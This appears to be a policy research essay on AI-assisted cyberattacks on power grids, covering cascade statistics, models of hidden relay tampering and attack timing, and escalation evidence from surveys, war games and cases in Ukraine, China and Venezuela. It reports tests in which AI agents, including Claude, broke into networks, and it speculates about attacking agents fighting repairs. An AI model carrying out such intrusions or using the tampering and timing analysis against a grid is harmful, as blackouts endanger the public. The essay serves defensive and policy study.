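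The comparison is also weaker because many traders' programs were reacting to the same prices on connected exchanges, while an attacking and a defending agent might hardly notice each other for months. The closest parallel on a grid may be the energy market, where Darius and colleagues describe trading agents that copy one another's behaviour and make prices unstable. The relays and power plants in Spain in 2025 also reacted, without any AI, to changes that other equipment had caused.

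The biggest difference is that a market crash is easier to stop and undo than a grid failure. An exchange can stop trading for five seconds and cancel bad trades afterwards. A grid operator can pause the software but not the flow of electricity, which has to stay in balance the whole time, and cannot undo a blackout afterwards. The 2010 crash inspired warnings of a "flash war", but it is also evidence that a simple automatic pause can work, at least where it is possible to pause everything at once.

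### A timetable for a contest

No test has followed two agents from the first break-in to the restoration of power. A rough timetable has to combine network tests with records of real blackouts:

| Phase | Time on record | What mostly sets the pace | Can people step in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access: getting into the utility's network | Unclear for agents, since most tests give them a starting point | Finding a way in without being noticed | Yes, if they notice |
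| Movement: reaching the grid's controls | Months for hackers in Ukraine; about 2 to 15 hours for software in many tests on IT networks | Layout of the network, skill of both agents | Often, but they may have only hours |
| Effect: power goes out | Seconds to minutes in a cascade | Relays and the physics of the grid | Rarely, once a cascade speeds up |
| Repair: power comes back | One to six hours in Ukraine in 2015; up to four days in parts of the United States in 2003 | Crews, working power stations, whether the attacker is still inside | Yes |

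The figures for movement are not directly comparable because hackers in Ukraine may have spent much of their time waiting, while the software in the tests tried to finish quickly. The hacking tool that Nyberg and colleagues used needed about two hours to reach its goals with no defender. A better-divided network can take much longer. Claude needed about 48 hours over five sessions to take over the undefended healthcare and government network, according to Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues. None of these times includes learning to operate a substation.

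AI therefore seems likely to shorten the movement phase most. This phase would also give two agents the most time to respond to each other. In the hours before the power supply is affected, a defender could find the intruder, change passwords or isolate a few computers. If it succeeds, the public may never learn about the contest.

Once a cascade begins, the agents may affect the outcome less than the relays do. The final collapse in Spain took 27 seconds, and a language model may need much of that time to read the data and choose an action. A smaller program trained for the task could respond in milliseconds, but someone would have to prepare it and decide in advance what it may do. Karangelos and colleagues describe the underlying choice as between preventive measures, which cost money even if no attack comes, and corrective measures, which operators must carry out quickly and under stress.

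The contest could resume during repairs, with the attacking agent reopening breakers as engineers close them. The utility could send crews to close the breakers by hand, as in Ukraine, but this would be slow if hundreds of sites were without power.

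## Why can neither side predict how large a blackout will be?

The size of a blackout depends on how many failures follow the first one, and neither the attacker nor the defender knows enough about the grid's condition at the time to predict that. Records of past blackouts and models of cascades both suggest that the same attack could do almost nothing on one day and black out a region on another. However, most of the records concern storms and accidents rather than attacks. Some kinds of outage are also much easier to predict than others.

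### What neither side knows

The spare capacity on a grid's lines changes constantly with demand and weather, so an attacker who studies the grid in March will face different conditions if the order comes in August. When a heavily loaded line fails, it pushes more power onto other lines, which have less room for it. *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2007) adds that the electrical disturbance is also larger and nearby protection equipment is more likely to malfunction. Weather also starts many blackouts. *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series of Electric Power System Blackouts* (Carreras, Newman and colleagues, 2004) counts 427 North American transmission blackouts between 1984 and 1998, about half of them related to weather. Using the same database, *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* (Weron and Simonsen) finds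 that roughly 30 per cent of blackouts happened in July and August.

Some protection equipment has faults that appear only under stress, which engineers call hidden failures. A relay with a wrong setting can sit in a substation for years without causing trouble, until a neighbouring line disconnects and the resulting power surge makes the relay cut off a healthy line as well. Stockton mentions low relay settings on lines from an Ontario hydroelectric plant, which helped start the 1965 blackout in the American Northeast, and faulty settings that caused unnecessary disconnections in the Southwest in 2011. If a utility's own engineers don't know about a wrong setting, an intruder who steals their records may not learn of it either.

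Operators are hard to predict too. They may cut off customers early, late or never, and a reasonable step can make things worse, as in Spain in 2025. A defending AI agent would add another decision-maker whose choices the attacker would have to guess.

Both sides also depend on measurements that may be false or missing. If an attacker falsifies the data, operators respond to conditions that don't exist, and the attacker has to predict that response. An attacker that cuts the utility's data links may also lose track of the effects of its own moves if it relied on the same measurements.

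Engineers took months to explain the 2003 and 2025 blackouts. Forecasting a blackout during an attack must be harder, because forecasters have less information and little time.

### The heavy tail

Adult heights cluster around an average, and nobody is ten times as tall as anybody else. Blackout sizes have what statisticians call a heavy tail, which means that very large cases are rare but much less rare than a bell curve would suggest. Above some minimum size, the chance that a blackout exceeds size *x* roughly follows a power law:

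chance of exceeding *x* ≈ C × *x*^(−α)

C is a constant, and α sets how quickly blackouts become rarer as their size increases. When α is 1, a blackout twice as large is half as likely. A smaller α means a heavier tail.

The best long record for North America covers 1984 to 2006. Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016), in *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk*, used it to estimate α in two ways:

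| Grid | α for power lost | α for customers disconnected |
|---|---|---|
| Western Interconnection | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Eastern Interconnection | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| All of North America, including Texas | 1.16 | 0.82 |

The power law fits well in every case except power lost on the Eastern Interconnection, where the researchers think there were too few large blackouts for a reliable fit. Dobson and colleagues list similar results from Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and China.

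In the western grid, the power law starts at about 260 MW. Of the blackouts above that size, about one in ten should exceed 2,600 MW and about one in a hundred should exceed 26,000 MW. If the chances fell exponentially instead, with the same one in ten exceeding 2,600 MW, only about one in 100 billion would exceed 26,000 MW. The western grid had a blackout of about 30,000 MW in August 1996.

Local distribution networks show the same pattern. Ahmad and Dobson (2025), in *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost*, studied outages at five American utilities and found values of α from 0.73 to 1.47. At one utility, the costliest event cost $5,063 per customer served, nearly 5,000 times the threshold for counting an event as large. They conclude that there is no typical large event. For four of the five utilities, estimating the average cost of a large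 event as reliably as the average logarithm of that cost would take at least a hundred times as many recorded events. *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI* (2026) also recommends using logarithms to measure the customer time lost in large events at five American utilities.

Damage to equipment seems to vary less than the effect on people. *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages* (2026) reports that, at one utility, α was 1.3 for the number of outages in an event and 0.83 for the customer minutes lost. If attacks behave like storms in this respect, a government could have a fair idea of how much equipment its attack will disable but a much poorer idea of how many people will lose power, or for how long.

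The power law describes only the largest events. *Analysis of major failures in Europe's power grid* (2009) found that it covered 15 per cent of events when event size was measured as undelivered energy, and fewer than 10 per cent when it was measured as lost power.

A heavy tail in the sizes of hundreds of blackouts also doesn't prove that the size of a blackout caused by a particular attack is unpredictable. Some of the spread comes from differences between the triggers, since an ice storm does more damage than a single failed transformer. An attacker chooses the trigger, which removes that part of the uncertainty. How much uncertainty remains depends partly on why the tail exists, and researchers disagree about that.

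### What causes the tail?

Carreras, Dobson, Newman and their colleagues think grids drift towards a state in which failures of almost any size can happen. A grid with plenty of spare capacity has few blackouts, so companies use it harder as demand grows by a few per cent a year. After a large blackout, they upgrade the parts that failed, and then demand catches up again. Physicists call this kind of drift self-organised criticality. The standard example is a sandpile, which gets steeper as grains fall on it until it sheds avalanches of every size. In their 2004 paper, Carreras and colleagues found that the pattern of blackout sizes closely matched that of avalanches in a simulated sandpile.

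Dobson and colleagues warn that some measures against small blackouts could eventually make large ones more frequent, because the grid adapts to them. Defending agents that become very good at preventing small outages might have the same effect if utilities respond by running the grid closer to its limits.

Weron and Simonsen confirmed the heavy tail but doubted the sandpile explanation. The waiting times between blackouts didn't follow the exponential curve that sandpile avalanches do, and blackouts were more common in summer. Carreras, Newman and Dobson replied in 2016 that waiting times reflect how often something triggers a blackout, not how far the failures then spread. That seems right, and a trigger rate that changes slowly over the years fits the data. But their longer record also weakened their own argument that blackouts, like sandpile avalanches, affect later ones long afterward.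 They found only mild signs of this in the eastern grid and no clear signs in the western one.

A simpler explanation is that city sizes have a heavy tail too. Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart (2020), in *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids*, argue that when line failures split a grid into pieces, the shortage in each piece depends mainly on the largest city affected. They found similar values of α for American cities and blackouts. They also simulated cascades on a model of the German grid, starting each with one random line failure. Nearly 98 per cent of the blackouts involved only one split at a moderate load, and 90 per cent did at a high load. But the model has fewer than 600 nodes, too few to reproduce the heavy tail.

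In other simulations, cascades end up either very small or very large. In *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid and the Motter and Lai model*, Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues (2020) describe such studies and try to reconcile them with the power law by varying how much overload a line can tolerate and the rules by which overloaded lines fail.

How well an attacker can predict or control a blackout's size depends on which explanation is right. If city sizes explain the tail, an attacker who knows where the grid will split can estimate the damage from a map and census data. If the grid is near a critical point, the damage depends on a long chain of failures that a map doesn't show. If cascades are either tiny or enormous, a medium-sized blackout is the least likely outcome, even though a government may want one that is large enough to alarm its rival but too small to start a war.

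### A model of how failures multiply

Dobson and colleagues use a branching process to describe how a cascade grows, much as one might describe a family tree. Each failure directly causes *k* further failures on average, and each of those causes *k* more. When *k* is below 1, the cascade eventually dies out, and the average total from one initial failure is:

1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *k*)

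The average hides most of what matters. If the number of direct follow-on failures has a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent rare events, the standard deviation of the total is the square root of *k* ÷ (1 − *k*)³. This gives:

| *k* | Average total | Standard deviation | Stops at the first failure | More than ten failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 61% | 1% |
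| 0.8 | 5 | 10 | 45% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 30 | 41% | 17% |

At *k* = 0.8, an attacker who disables one line has a 45 per cent chance of causing no further failures and an 11 per cent chance of ending up with more than ten. Few attacks come close to the average of five failures. A small error in *k* also matters, because an attacker who thinks it is 0.8 when it is 0.9 will underestimate the average damage by half.

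The model suggests that a government can predict the damage from a massive attack better than the damage from a limited one, at least relative to the average total. If an attacker causes 25 initial failures at *k* = 0.8 and the chains they set off are independent, the average total is 125 failures, with a standard deviation of 50, or 40 per cent of the average. For a single initial failure, the standard deviation is 200 per cent of the average. The chains on a real grid would affect one another, so the true spread would probably be wider, but some of the variation between them would still cancel out.

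A grid under stress has a higher *k*, and the change can be abrupt. Dobson and colleagues describe a model with 1,000 identical components, in which each failure adds a little load to all the other components. They applied the same small disturbance at different load levels. When the average load was 60 per cent of a component's limit, nothing failed in 61 per cent of cases, and large cascades were very unlikely. At 90 per cent, nothing failed in 14 per cent of cases, and all 1,000 components failed in 80 per cent. Cascades of intermediate size never happened. More realistic simulations, including one of a European grid with 1,000 connection points, also show blackouts growing sharply once demand passes a certain level.

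The model simplifies real grids, where components differ, *k* can change during a cascade, and operators or a defending agent can lower *k* by cutting demand in time. It also counts failures rather than customers. At *k* = 1 it produces a power law with an α of 0.5, while the North American data give values closer to 1. The model is therefore a poor tool for forecasting a particular blackout, but it explains how the same cause can have such different effects even when no one makes a mistake.

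### Hidden tampering on a simulated grid

The models described so far start with a random failure. In *Model-based Evaluation of the Resilience of Critical Infrastructures under Cyber Attacks*, Netkachov, Popov and Salako (2014) of City University London added a hacker. They simulated Nordic32, a test grid based on Sweden's, with 32 substations that normally deliver 10,940 MW. Equipment broke down at random and recovered, as on a real grid. The hacker regularly tried to get past a substation's firewall, and a detection system sometimes stopped the attempt. A successful attack affected one piece of equipment. They ran each scenario 200 times, and each run covered ten simulated years.

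The study compared two kinds of attacker. One targeted the five largest generators and the five largest centres of demand, and switched one off each time it got in. The other chose substations at random and secretly altered the protection on a line so that the line would disconnect too easily. The change had no effect until a later accident shifted power onto that line.

The random, hidden attacker did far more harm. Average supply under the visible attacks was indistinguishable from supply with no attacks at all. Under hidden attacks, it fell to between 5,000 and 8,000 MW if nobody ever checked the settings. Regular inspections prevented most of this loss, but even with daily inspections the hidden attacks did more damage than the visible ones. Netkachov's later thesis, *Quantitative Resilience Assessment of Critical Infrastructures using High-Performance Simulations* (2023), includes further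 work on the same grid and reports that installing two breakers of different designs also reduced the damage.

The ten-year average is a poor measure for a crisis. A total blackout lasting a day would lower it by less than 0.03 per cent, so a visible attack could cause a national emergency and barely change the average. The team also recorded the lowest supply in each run, and hidden attacks did more damage by that measure too. The scenario without inspections is the least realistic, since the researchers doubt that such large losses would go unnoticed for long.

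An attacker who uses hidden tampering cannot control when the damage occurs, because an accident has to trigger it. That accident may come years too late or in the middle of negotiations that both governments want to succeed. The size of the damage depends on where the accident happens and how many altered settings have built up by then. The tampering adds hidden failures to a grid that probably has some already.

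Netkachov acknowledges that the main weakness of such models is that their important results are hard to validate. Modellers can check the models against normal operation, but large attacks are so rare that there is little data on them for comparison.

### When should a hidden attacker strike?

Mangel and McEver (2021), in *Modeling Coupled Nonlinear Multilayered Dynamics*, asked how long an attacker should wait. They borrowed their equations from the study of disease. A utility's network has 100 components, and an intruder infects some from outside, after which infected components infect others. The more components the intruder controls, the more likely the defender is to notice. If the defender finds the intrusion first, the attack is worth nothing. The value of striking at a given moment is therefore:

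expected value = components under control × chance of still being hidden

The first number rises with time and the second falls, so there is a best moment in between. Solving the equations with Mangel and McEver's baseline numbers gives:

| Components under control | Chance of still being hidden | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 79% | 7.9 |
| 20 | 51% | 10.1 |
| 40 | 15% | 5.9 |

The attacker's best moment comes when it controls 20 components. By then, there is almost an even chance that the defender has already found the intruder. If the attacker cares about how much the grid's performance drops, rather than how many components it controls, the best moment comes earlier.

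Decoys are fake components that do no useful work but are good at detecting intruders. As the researchers raised the share of decoys from zero to a quarter, the defender found intrusions sooner and at more consistent times, with fewer components infected. Once the defender's countermeasures were running, however, the system recovered to only about 70 per cent of its original performance, partly because the countermeasures used computing capacity.

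The researchers also connected the network to a simple grid with one generator and one utility, whose customers had smart meters that could send false information about demand. The grid's survival depended on how many meters the attacker controlled when the defender noticed, and on how strongly the grid damped disturbances. The same intrusion could therefore do no harm or bring down the grid, depending on when the defender found it.

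All these numbers are illustrative, and Mangel and McEver did not measure them on a real network. But the model shows a problem that better hacking alone would not solve. The best moment to attack depends on the state of the network, not on when a crisis occurs. When a president asks for a blackout, the intruder may not yet control much of the network, or the defender may have already removed the intruder. AI agents that spread faster could shorten the wait, but they would gain little if they were also easier to detect.

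### A limited attack may not stay limited

According to Stockton, the US Department of Defense believes that China's military has considered "demonstration" cyberattacks on a few targets, which would create "clear awing effects" on the United States. Such an attack is meant to show what the attacker could do while withholding most of its capability. The attacker must therefore limit the size of the outage, which it may have little ability to do on a transmission grid under stress. In the branching model with *k* at 0.8, about 5% of attacks that disable a single line end with more than 20 failures.

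The attack may also fail because its effect is too small. If the grid absorbs an attack meant as a demonstration and no customer loses power, the attack shows very little. The attacker may then be tempted to try again with more targets, perhaps on a day when the grid is weaker.

The defender has the opposite problem of inferring the attacker's intention from the damage. Two governments could each disable the same line, one as a warning and the other in the hope of causing a national collapse. The defender could not tell from the size of the blackout which government it was facing, because a small outage could be a successful warning or a failed attempt to cause a collapse.

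If the two governments choose different numbers of targets, the damage gives some information, but often not much. Suppose one disables a single line and the other five, *k* is 0.8, and the defender considers both equally likely beforehand. If ten lines fail in total, there is still about a 21 per cent chance that the attacker disabled only one. Investigators could improve this estimate by finding out which lines the intruder switched off and which the relays disconnected. They would need trustworthy records, but the two agents may have spent the previous hour altering or cutting off the systems that keep them.

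### What an attacker can predict

Attackers can reduce the uncertainty by studying the grid beforehand. Stockton reports that dozens of Chinese researchers have published work on how cascades spread through the American grid. Some of them used data on the western network to identify the substations whose loss would do the most damage. An American threat intelligence company counted more than 2,700 reports by Chinese organisations on the grid's vulnerabilities since 2010. Some of this research may be purely defensive, and American engineers do similar work. Stockton expects AI to make such maps and simulations more precise. But even a very good simulation can't account for hidden failures, because they are missing from the data it relies on.

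Some outages happen without a cascade. If a substation is a town's only source of power, switching it off blacks out the town, and anyone with a customer list can count the people affected. The 2015 outage in Ukraine was of this type. An attacker can also wait for a mild day with light demand, when a failure is less likely to spread.

AI agents could make this direct approach more practical. Stockton thinks AI could help China plan and carry out individual attacks on more targets, instead of relying on a cascade to black out a whole interconnection. An attacker that can switch off each target separately depends less on luck. But it can estimate only the blackout's minimum size, because enough simultaneous disconnections could still start a cascade it didn't want.

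Uncertainty may also discourage attacks, depending on what the attacker fears. The heavy tail should make a government cautious if it wants to send a warning, because it has reason to fear doing too much damage. A government that wants to stop an army from reaching its ports is more worried about doing too little. Stockton's proposal to split the American grid into prepared islands is aimed at this second kind of attacker. He argues that if the islands kept power flowing to ports and bases, China's leaders would be less confident that an attack would achieve its purpose. However, islands that contained a cascade would also make a limited attack more likely to stay limited, which might make an attack meant as a warning seem less risky.

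## Do cyberattacks on power grids make a crisis between states worse?

No cyberattack on a power grid is publicly known to have turned a dispute into a war. In surveys and war games, people respond less violently to a hack than to a bomb that does the same damage. But the known blackouts caused by hackers all happened in countries that were already fighting, so nobody has seen how a government would respond if hackers cut its power during a crisis short of war.

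### Four ways an attack could affect a crisis

Healey and Jervis (2020) argue in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* that the effect of a cyberattack depends on how close the two states already are to war. They describe four mechanisms, and a grid example of each makes them easier to compare.

**Pressure release** means that a leader who feels pressure to act can choose a cyberattack instead of missiles. It applies in relative peace, or when everyone involved strongly wants to limit the conflict. In June 2019, after Iran attacked oil tankers and shot down an American drone, President Trump cancelled airstrikes that might have killed about 150 people. He allowed a cyberattack on Iranian computer systems instead, and Iran did not respond violently. In a grid attack, a government that had considered bombing a port might instead cut power to the port's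 offices for an hour.

**Spark** applies when hacking itself causes the crisis. As societies depend more on their networks, states compete harder over them and take more risks. Even when no crisis is under way, an intruder exploring a utility's controls might cause a winter blackout that kills people, and the victim's government would have to respond.

**Pull out the big guns** applies when a severe crisis over something else, such as territory, makes governments abandon their peacetime restraint. A state that had only mapped its rival's grid for years might shut that grid down because it expected to lose an island.

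**Escalation inversion** applies when leaders think war is likely and see an advantage in going first. A hidden route into a network can become useless once the defender finds it, so the attacker is under pressure to use it early. If a utility began searching its systems during a standoff, an attacker with hidden access might cut power to the ports before the rival's troops could board their ships. Healey and Jervis compare this pressure with the mobilisation timetables that hurried governments into the First World War.

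The inversion depends on leaders believing that surprise attacks work, whether or not they do. The historian Lawrence Freedman, whom Healey and Jervis quote, doubts that a surprise attack would bring lasting political gains, because the victims would fight back even while struggling to restore power. That is a good reason not to launch such an attack, but leaders might do so anyway, since they have started wars based on worse calculations.

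There is far more evidence for pressure release than for the other three. Healey and Jervis accept that cyber conflict has not yet escalated into war, and they base their case for the spark on a trend. The American military's central cyber force grew from 25 people in 1998 to more than 900 in 2011 and at least 6,200 in 2018, while attacks became bolder. Part of this growth may reflect the spread of computers, but Healey and Jervis reply that even technically similar operations became more aggressive. Hackers who broke into American presidential campaigns in 2008 only collected information, whereas in 2016 Russia released stolen emails to influence the election.

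### The same damage by different means

The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested whether the method of an attack matters to people when the damage is the same. As they explain in Good Authority, they recruited almost 1,100 Americans through an online labour market and had each read about an attack on critical infrastructure. Slides by Schneider (2018) list nine scenarios in which an American power plant is attacked by hacking, conventional weapons or nuclear weapons, with varying consequences.

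When the attack killed thousands of people, support for retaliatory airstrikes was:

| Means of attack | Support for airstrikes |
|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 42% |
| Conventional attack | 55% |
| Nuclear attack | 62% |

Kreps and Schneider found that people were generally less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack, but the size of the difference is uncertain. If they divided the respondents evenly, about 120 people read each scenario, and the margin of error on the gap between two scenarios would be around 12 percentage points, almost as large as the 13-point gap between cyber and conventional attacks. Even after a cyberattack, 42 per cent is substantial support for a president who wants to order a bombing.

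Respondents may also have struggled to imagine a cyberattack that kills thousands, because none ever has. In *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021) ran experiments about attacks on infrastructure in the United States, Britain and Israel, and found strong support for retaliation only when the cyberattack was lethal. Deaths in a blackout may come days after the power fails, so a government could choose a mild response at first and face a much angrier public once people die.

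Healey and Jervis find these surveys worrying because an adversary has more reason to try a surprise cyberattack if Americans would not take it very seriously. An attacker who relied on the survey would also be taking a large risk, because the 42 per cent might become a majority.

### What players do in war games

Unlike surveys, which ask people for a quick opinion, war games put people in a group, give them roles and make them argue about what to do. Schneider's *What War Games Tell Us About the Use of Cyber Weapons* examines six games held at the U.S. Naval War College between 2011 and 2016, each with 150 to 200 government experts and senior leaders. The adversary and the intensity of the crisis varied from game to game.

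In all six games, the American side suffered large cyberattacks, some of which had effects in allied countries comparable to those of nuclear weapons. The organisers told the players who was responsible, which should have made retaliation easier. No American team responded to the cyberattacks, and one player explained that "this is cyber—it's different psychologically."

The players were just as reluctant to launch cyberattacks of their own. In five of the six games, they did so only after conventional weapons had caused destruction, and they were more willing to put forces on nuclear alert than to launch a cyberattack. Many feared that a cyberattack could lead to nuclear war. In the sixth game, the American leader attacked early with cyber weapons and followed up with a large conventional offensive, apparently because that one player had a greater appetite for risk.

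Six games is a small sample. Even if each American team had a one-in-three chance of retaliating, there would be about a 9 per cent chance that none of the six would. Nearly all the players were also thinking as Americans, who can absorb an attack because their conventional forces are so strong. A weaker state might not feel it could wait.

In an interview with the news site The Record, Schneider suggests that uncertainty gives people emotional distance. After a hack of the grid, someone has to work out whether the cause was an attack, an accident or an equipment failure, and this delay allows a calmer decision. She says this explanation is a hunch. It also depends on the government having time and not already expecting an attack. A government in a standoff over a strait may immediately assume that a blackout is an attack.

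Players in other games were similarly cautious. The Monkey Cage (2018) reports that players acting as Chinese leaders preferred to wait, gather intelligence and lobby diplomatically. In a related survey of 800 people, about 52 per cent chose to de-escalate, 30 per cent chose minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 per cent wanted a more aggressive response.

Players in a later and larger game showed less restraint in using cyberattacks. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), 580 players in 115 teams responded to a neighbour that had seized a disputed region. Even in the milder of two scenarios, when most teams relied on diplomacy and sanctions, 30 per cent launched cyberattacks on civilian targets and 40 per cent on military ones. These players came from several countries and many professions, so the difference may reflect who was playing rather than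 a change in attitudes over time.

Fischerkeller (2021), in *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises*, draws a different lesson from the Naval War College games. He argues that if experienced officials believe cyberattacks are escalatory, leaders should not count on using them to calm a crisis. However, the players' behaviour is harder to interpret than this suggests, because they feared the reaction to their own attacks but hardly reacted to anyone else's. They may have misjudged how their opponents would react, or an opponent with different forces and fears might have reacted as they expected.

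### Rivalries on record

Data on real disputes are free of the artificiality of games. Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* describes a database of 433 cyber incidents between rival states. Of these, 61 per cent were espionage, 28 per cent were simple disruption, and 10.7 per cent, or about 46 incidents, were more serious attacks that degraded the target's systems.

Using an earlier version of the data, Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness found that rivals usually respond only to minor incidents, and in kind. Healey and Jervis agree that states have not answered other states' cyberattacks with military force. The main public case of a military response is Israel's 2019 airstrike on a Hamas hacking unit's building. Hamas is not a state, and the building was empty because Israel had given a warning.

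Borghard and Lonergan, in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (2019), attribute the restraint to the limits of cyber weapons. A suitable weapon may not be ready when a crisis starts, its effects are uncertain and often small, and using it shows the victim which weakness to repair. Healey and Jervis accept that this holds in ordinary times but expect governments to care less about these drawbacks when they fear losing a war.

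Fischerkeller's more basic objection is that none of the disputes in the earlier database included a crisis. Political scientists use that word for a dispute in which leaders see a serious threat, feel short of time and think war has become more likely. By comparison, 23 per cent of the disputes in a standard database of military confrontations included a crisis in this sense. The earlier data therefore show how rivals behave day to day, but not whether cyberattacks make a crisis worse. He also points out that two nuclear-armed equals have never used cyberattacks against each other in a military crisis.

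Secrecy makes cyber conflict hard to study even outside a crisis. Healey and Jervis estimate that only a few dozen American officials know both what their government does to a particular adversary's networks and what that adversary does in return. A database may therefore list an attack but omit the secret operation that provoked it or the one that answered it.

### Ukraine and Poland

Russia's cyberattacks on Ukraine's grid drew no military response from Ukraine's partners. Ukraine's security service blamed Russia within days of the December 2015 blackout. The American government confirmed two months later that hackers had caused it, but did not publicly name Russia at the time. In 2020 the European Union imposed sanctions on the Russian military intelligence unit it held responsible, and American prosecutors charged six of the unit's officers. Both measures also covered other attacks. Russia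 denies involvement.

Ukraine had been fighting Russian-backed forces since 2014, and the few hours without power caused by the hack were a small part of that conflict. A month before the hack, saboteurs had cut power to most of Russian-annexed Crimea by blowing up the pylons that carried electricity there from Ukraine. Some observers saw the hack as a milder act of revenge for this sabotage, though nobody has proved that it was revenge.

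When hackers cut power again in October 2022, Russia was already firing missiles at Ukraine's power stations, so a separate response to the hackers would have made little sense.

The attack on Poland's energy sites in December 2025 is more relevant to a crisis between states, because Poland belongs to NATO and was not at war with Russia. Poland did not respond with force, but no customer lost power, so it had much less reason to retaliate than it would have had after a blackout.

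### The United States in Russia's grid

In June 2019 The New York Times reported that the United States had placed potentially crippling malware inside Russia's grid. Its sources, current and former officials, described the programme as partly a warning to Moscow and partly preparation for a conflict. The year before, American agencies had accused Russia of breaking into the networks of American energy companies.

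President Trump called the article "a virtual act of Treason" and said it was untrue. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said the article pointed to a possible cyberwar and that Russia's defences were coping with constant attacks from abroad. No public retaliation followed.

The accusation and the denial are public, but the malware's existence has not been publicly confirmed. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Russia showed restraint or had nothing to respond to. The newspaper also wrote that national security officials had raised no concerns about publication, which may mean they wanted Russia to know.

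If so, the signal was weak. Schneider's slides report no evidence from war games that cyber operations work as signals, partly because the target struggles to link an action to its effect. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a state can make a threat more believable by testing a missile in public, but revealing a cyber weapon may prompt the target to fix the weakness that the weapon exploits.

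### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is a hacking group that American agencies link to the Chinese state. In February 2024 those agencies, joined by partners in Canada, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, said the group had broken into American communications, energy, transport and water organisations and had kept access to some networks for at least five years. The agencies judged that it was preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a major crisis or war, because its targets and methods did not fit ordinary espionage.

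According to Stockton, American intelligence also assesses that China's leaders would use such attacks to try to cause panic in American society and interfere with the deployment of American forces. Causing panic requires cutting power to large numbers of people, while delaying an army may require cutting it only to a port and the railway that serves it.

China denies responsibility and has called Volt Typhoon an American invention. In April 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that, at a meeting in Geneva the previous December, Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged the intrusions and linked them to American support for Taiwan. The Chinese government has not confirmed this. The intrusions are well documented, but their purpose is an inference from the choice of targets. The group is not publicly known to have cut anyone's power.

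So far the United States has treated the intrusions as a security problem. It published warnings, and the FBI obtained court permission to remove malware from hundreds of routers that the hackers had used to hide their activity. This fits the pattern of restraint in peacetime. In a crisis, though, removing the intruders would take away an option that China had spent years preparing, and Chinese leaders who saw this happening might have to choose between using their access and losing it. But leaving the intruders in place would leave the defenders worse off if war came.

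### Caracas, January 2026

On 3 January 2026, American forces raided Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. President Trump said afterwards that the city's lights had been largely turned off "due to a certain expertise that we have". The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Dan Caine, said that U.S. Cyber Command had supported the raid, but did not say that it had cut the power.

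The New York Times later reported, citing American officials, that a cyberattack had caused the blackout. Most residents lost power for a few minutes, but some neighbourhoods near the base where Maduro was captured lost it for up to 36 hours. Venezuelan officials reported physical damage to substations. Both accounts may be partly true, since a cyberattack could explain the short outage and bombs the long one. The United States has published no technical evidence that would settle the question.

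The United States apparently used a grid attack on Caracas to make a military operation easier. If another capital loses power during a standoff, its leaders now have a recent reason to wonder whether an attack will follow. Caracas is a poor test of whether blackouts provoke wars, though, because American aircraft were already over the city.

### Why a grid is different from other targets

Millions of people notice a blackout at once, and their government has to say something. Most cyber incidents are thefts of information, which the public may not hear about for months, if ever, and which a government can ignore or answer quietly. CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S. Water Sector and the Iran Question*, on a series of attacks in 2026 that Iran may have carried out, argues that Iranian cyber operations aim to spread fear. A blackout would probably spread more fear than a fault at a water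 company that few customers notice.

Power cuts can also kill. Hospitals have backup generators, but patients who rely on medical equipment at home may not, and water pumps and heating often need electricity too. The public's wish for revenge seems to depend more on how deadly a cyberattack is than on anything else. Losing heating is more dangerous in cold weather, so the weather on the day could affect the political response as much as the attacker's intentions.

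Armed forces use the same grid as everyone else. In 2008 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that American military bases depended almost completely on commercial power. Bases have emergency generators, and some have microgrids, small networks that can run separately from the main grid. Stockton notes that microgrids are usually too small to include the water utilities and other services that critical facilities need. The western American grid also supplies the seaports through which forces would deploy to a war in East Asia.

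The defender may therefore have trouble telling a political warning from the opening of a military campaign. An attack on a port city's electricity both puts pressure on civilians and delays warships, whatever its purpose. Fischerkeller warns of the same problem with networks that serve both commercial and military users, where an attack on one harms the other. He also distinguishes two kinds of unintended escalation. Escalation is inadvertent when the attacker does what it meant to do but the victim sees it as more serious than the attacker expected, and accidental when the attack has effects that nobody ordered, as when an attack on a small local grid spreads to a large one. A blackout that reached a naval base could be both inadvertent and accidental escalation.

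### Could a blackout look like an attack on nuclear forces?

Nuclear forces depend on communications, early-warning sensors and command posts. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* argues that the danger of hacking these systems depends on how their networks are built, including how far they are entangled with conventional forces and civilian resources. The most important sites have their own backup power, so a civilian blackout would not normally disable them. A blackout might still make their operators nervous, particularly if a data link failed at the same time.

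*Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (Acton, 2020) describes ways a state might wrongly conclude that its nuclear deterrent was under attack. The state might mistake spying for an attack, or blame its opponent for something a third country did. Malware might also spread by accident from ordinary military systems to nuclear ones. Each of these could happen around a grid attack. For example, an investigator tracing a blackout might find the same intruder's tools in the network of a nearby missile base, where they had been collecting information for years.

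The results of the game by Schneider and colleagues are somewhat reassuring. The researchers told some teams that the enemy could hack their nuclear command system and stop them from launching. Most of these teams became more cautious, although the older theory predicts that they would be tempted to fire before they lost the chance. No team that had only this weakness used nuclear weapons, even after the enemy invaded.

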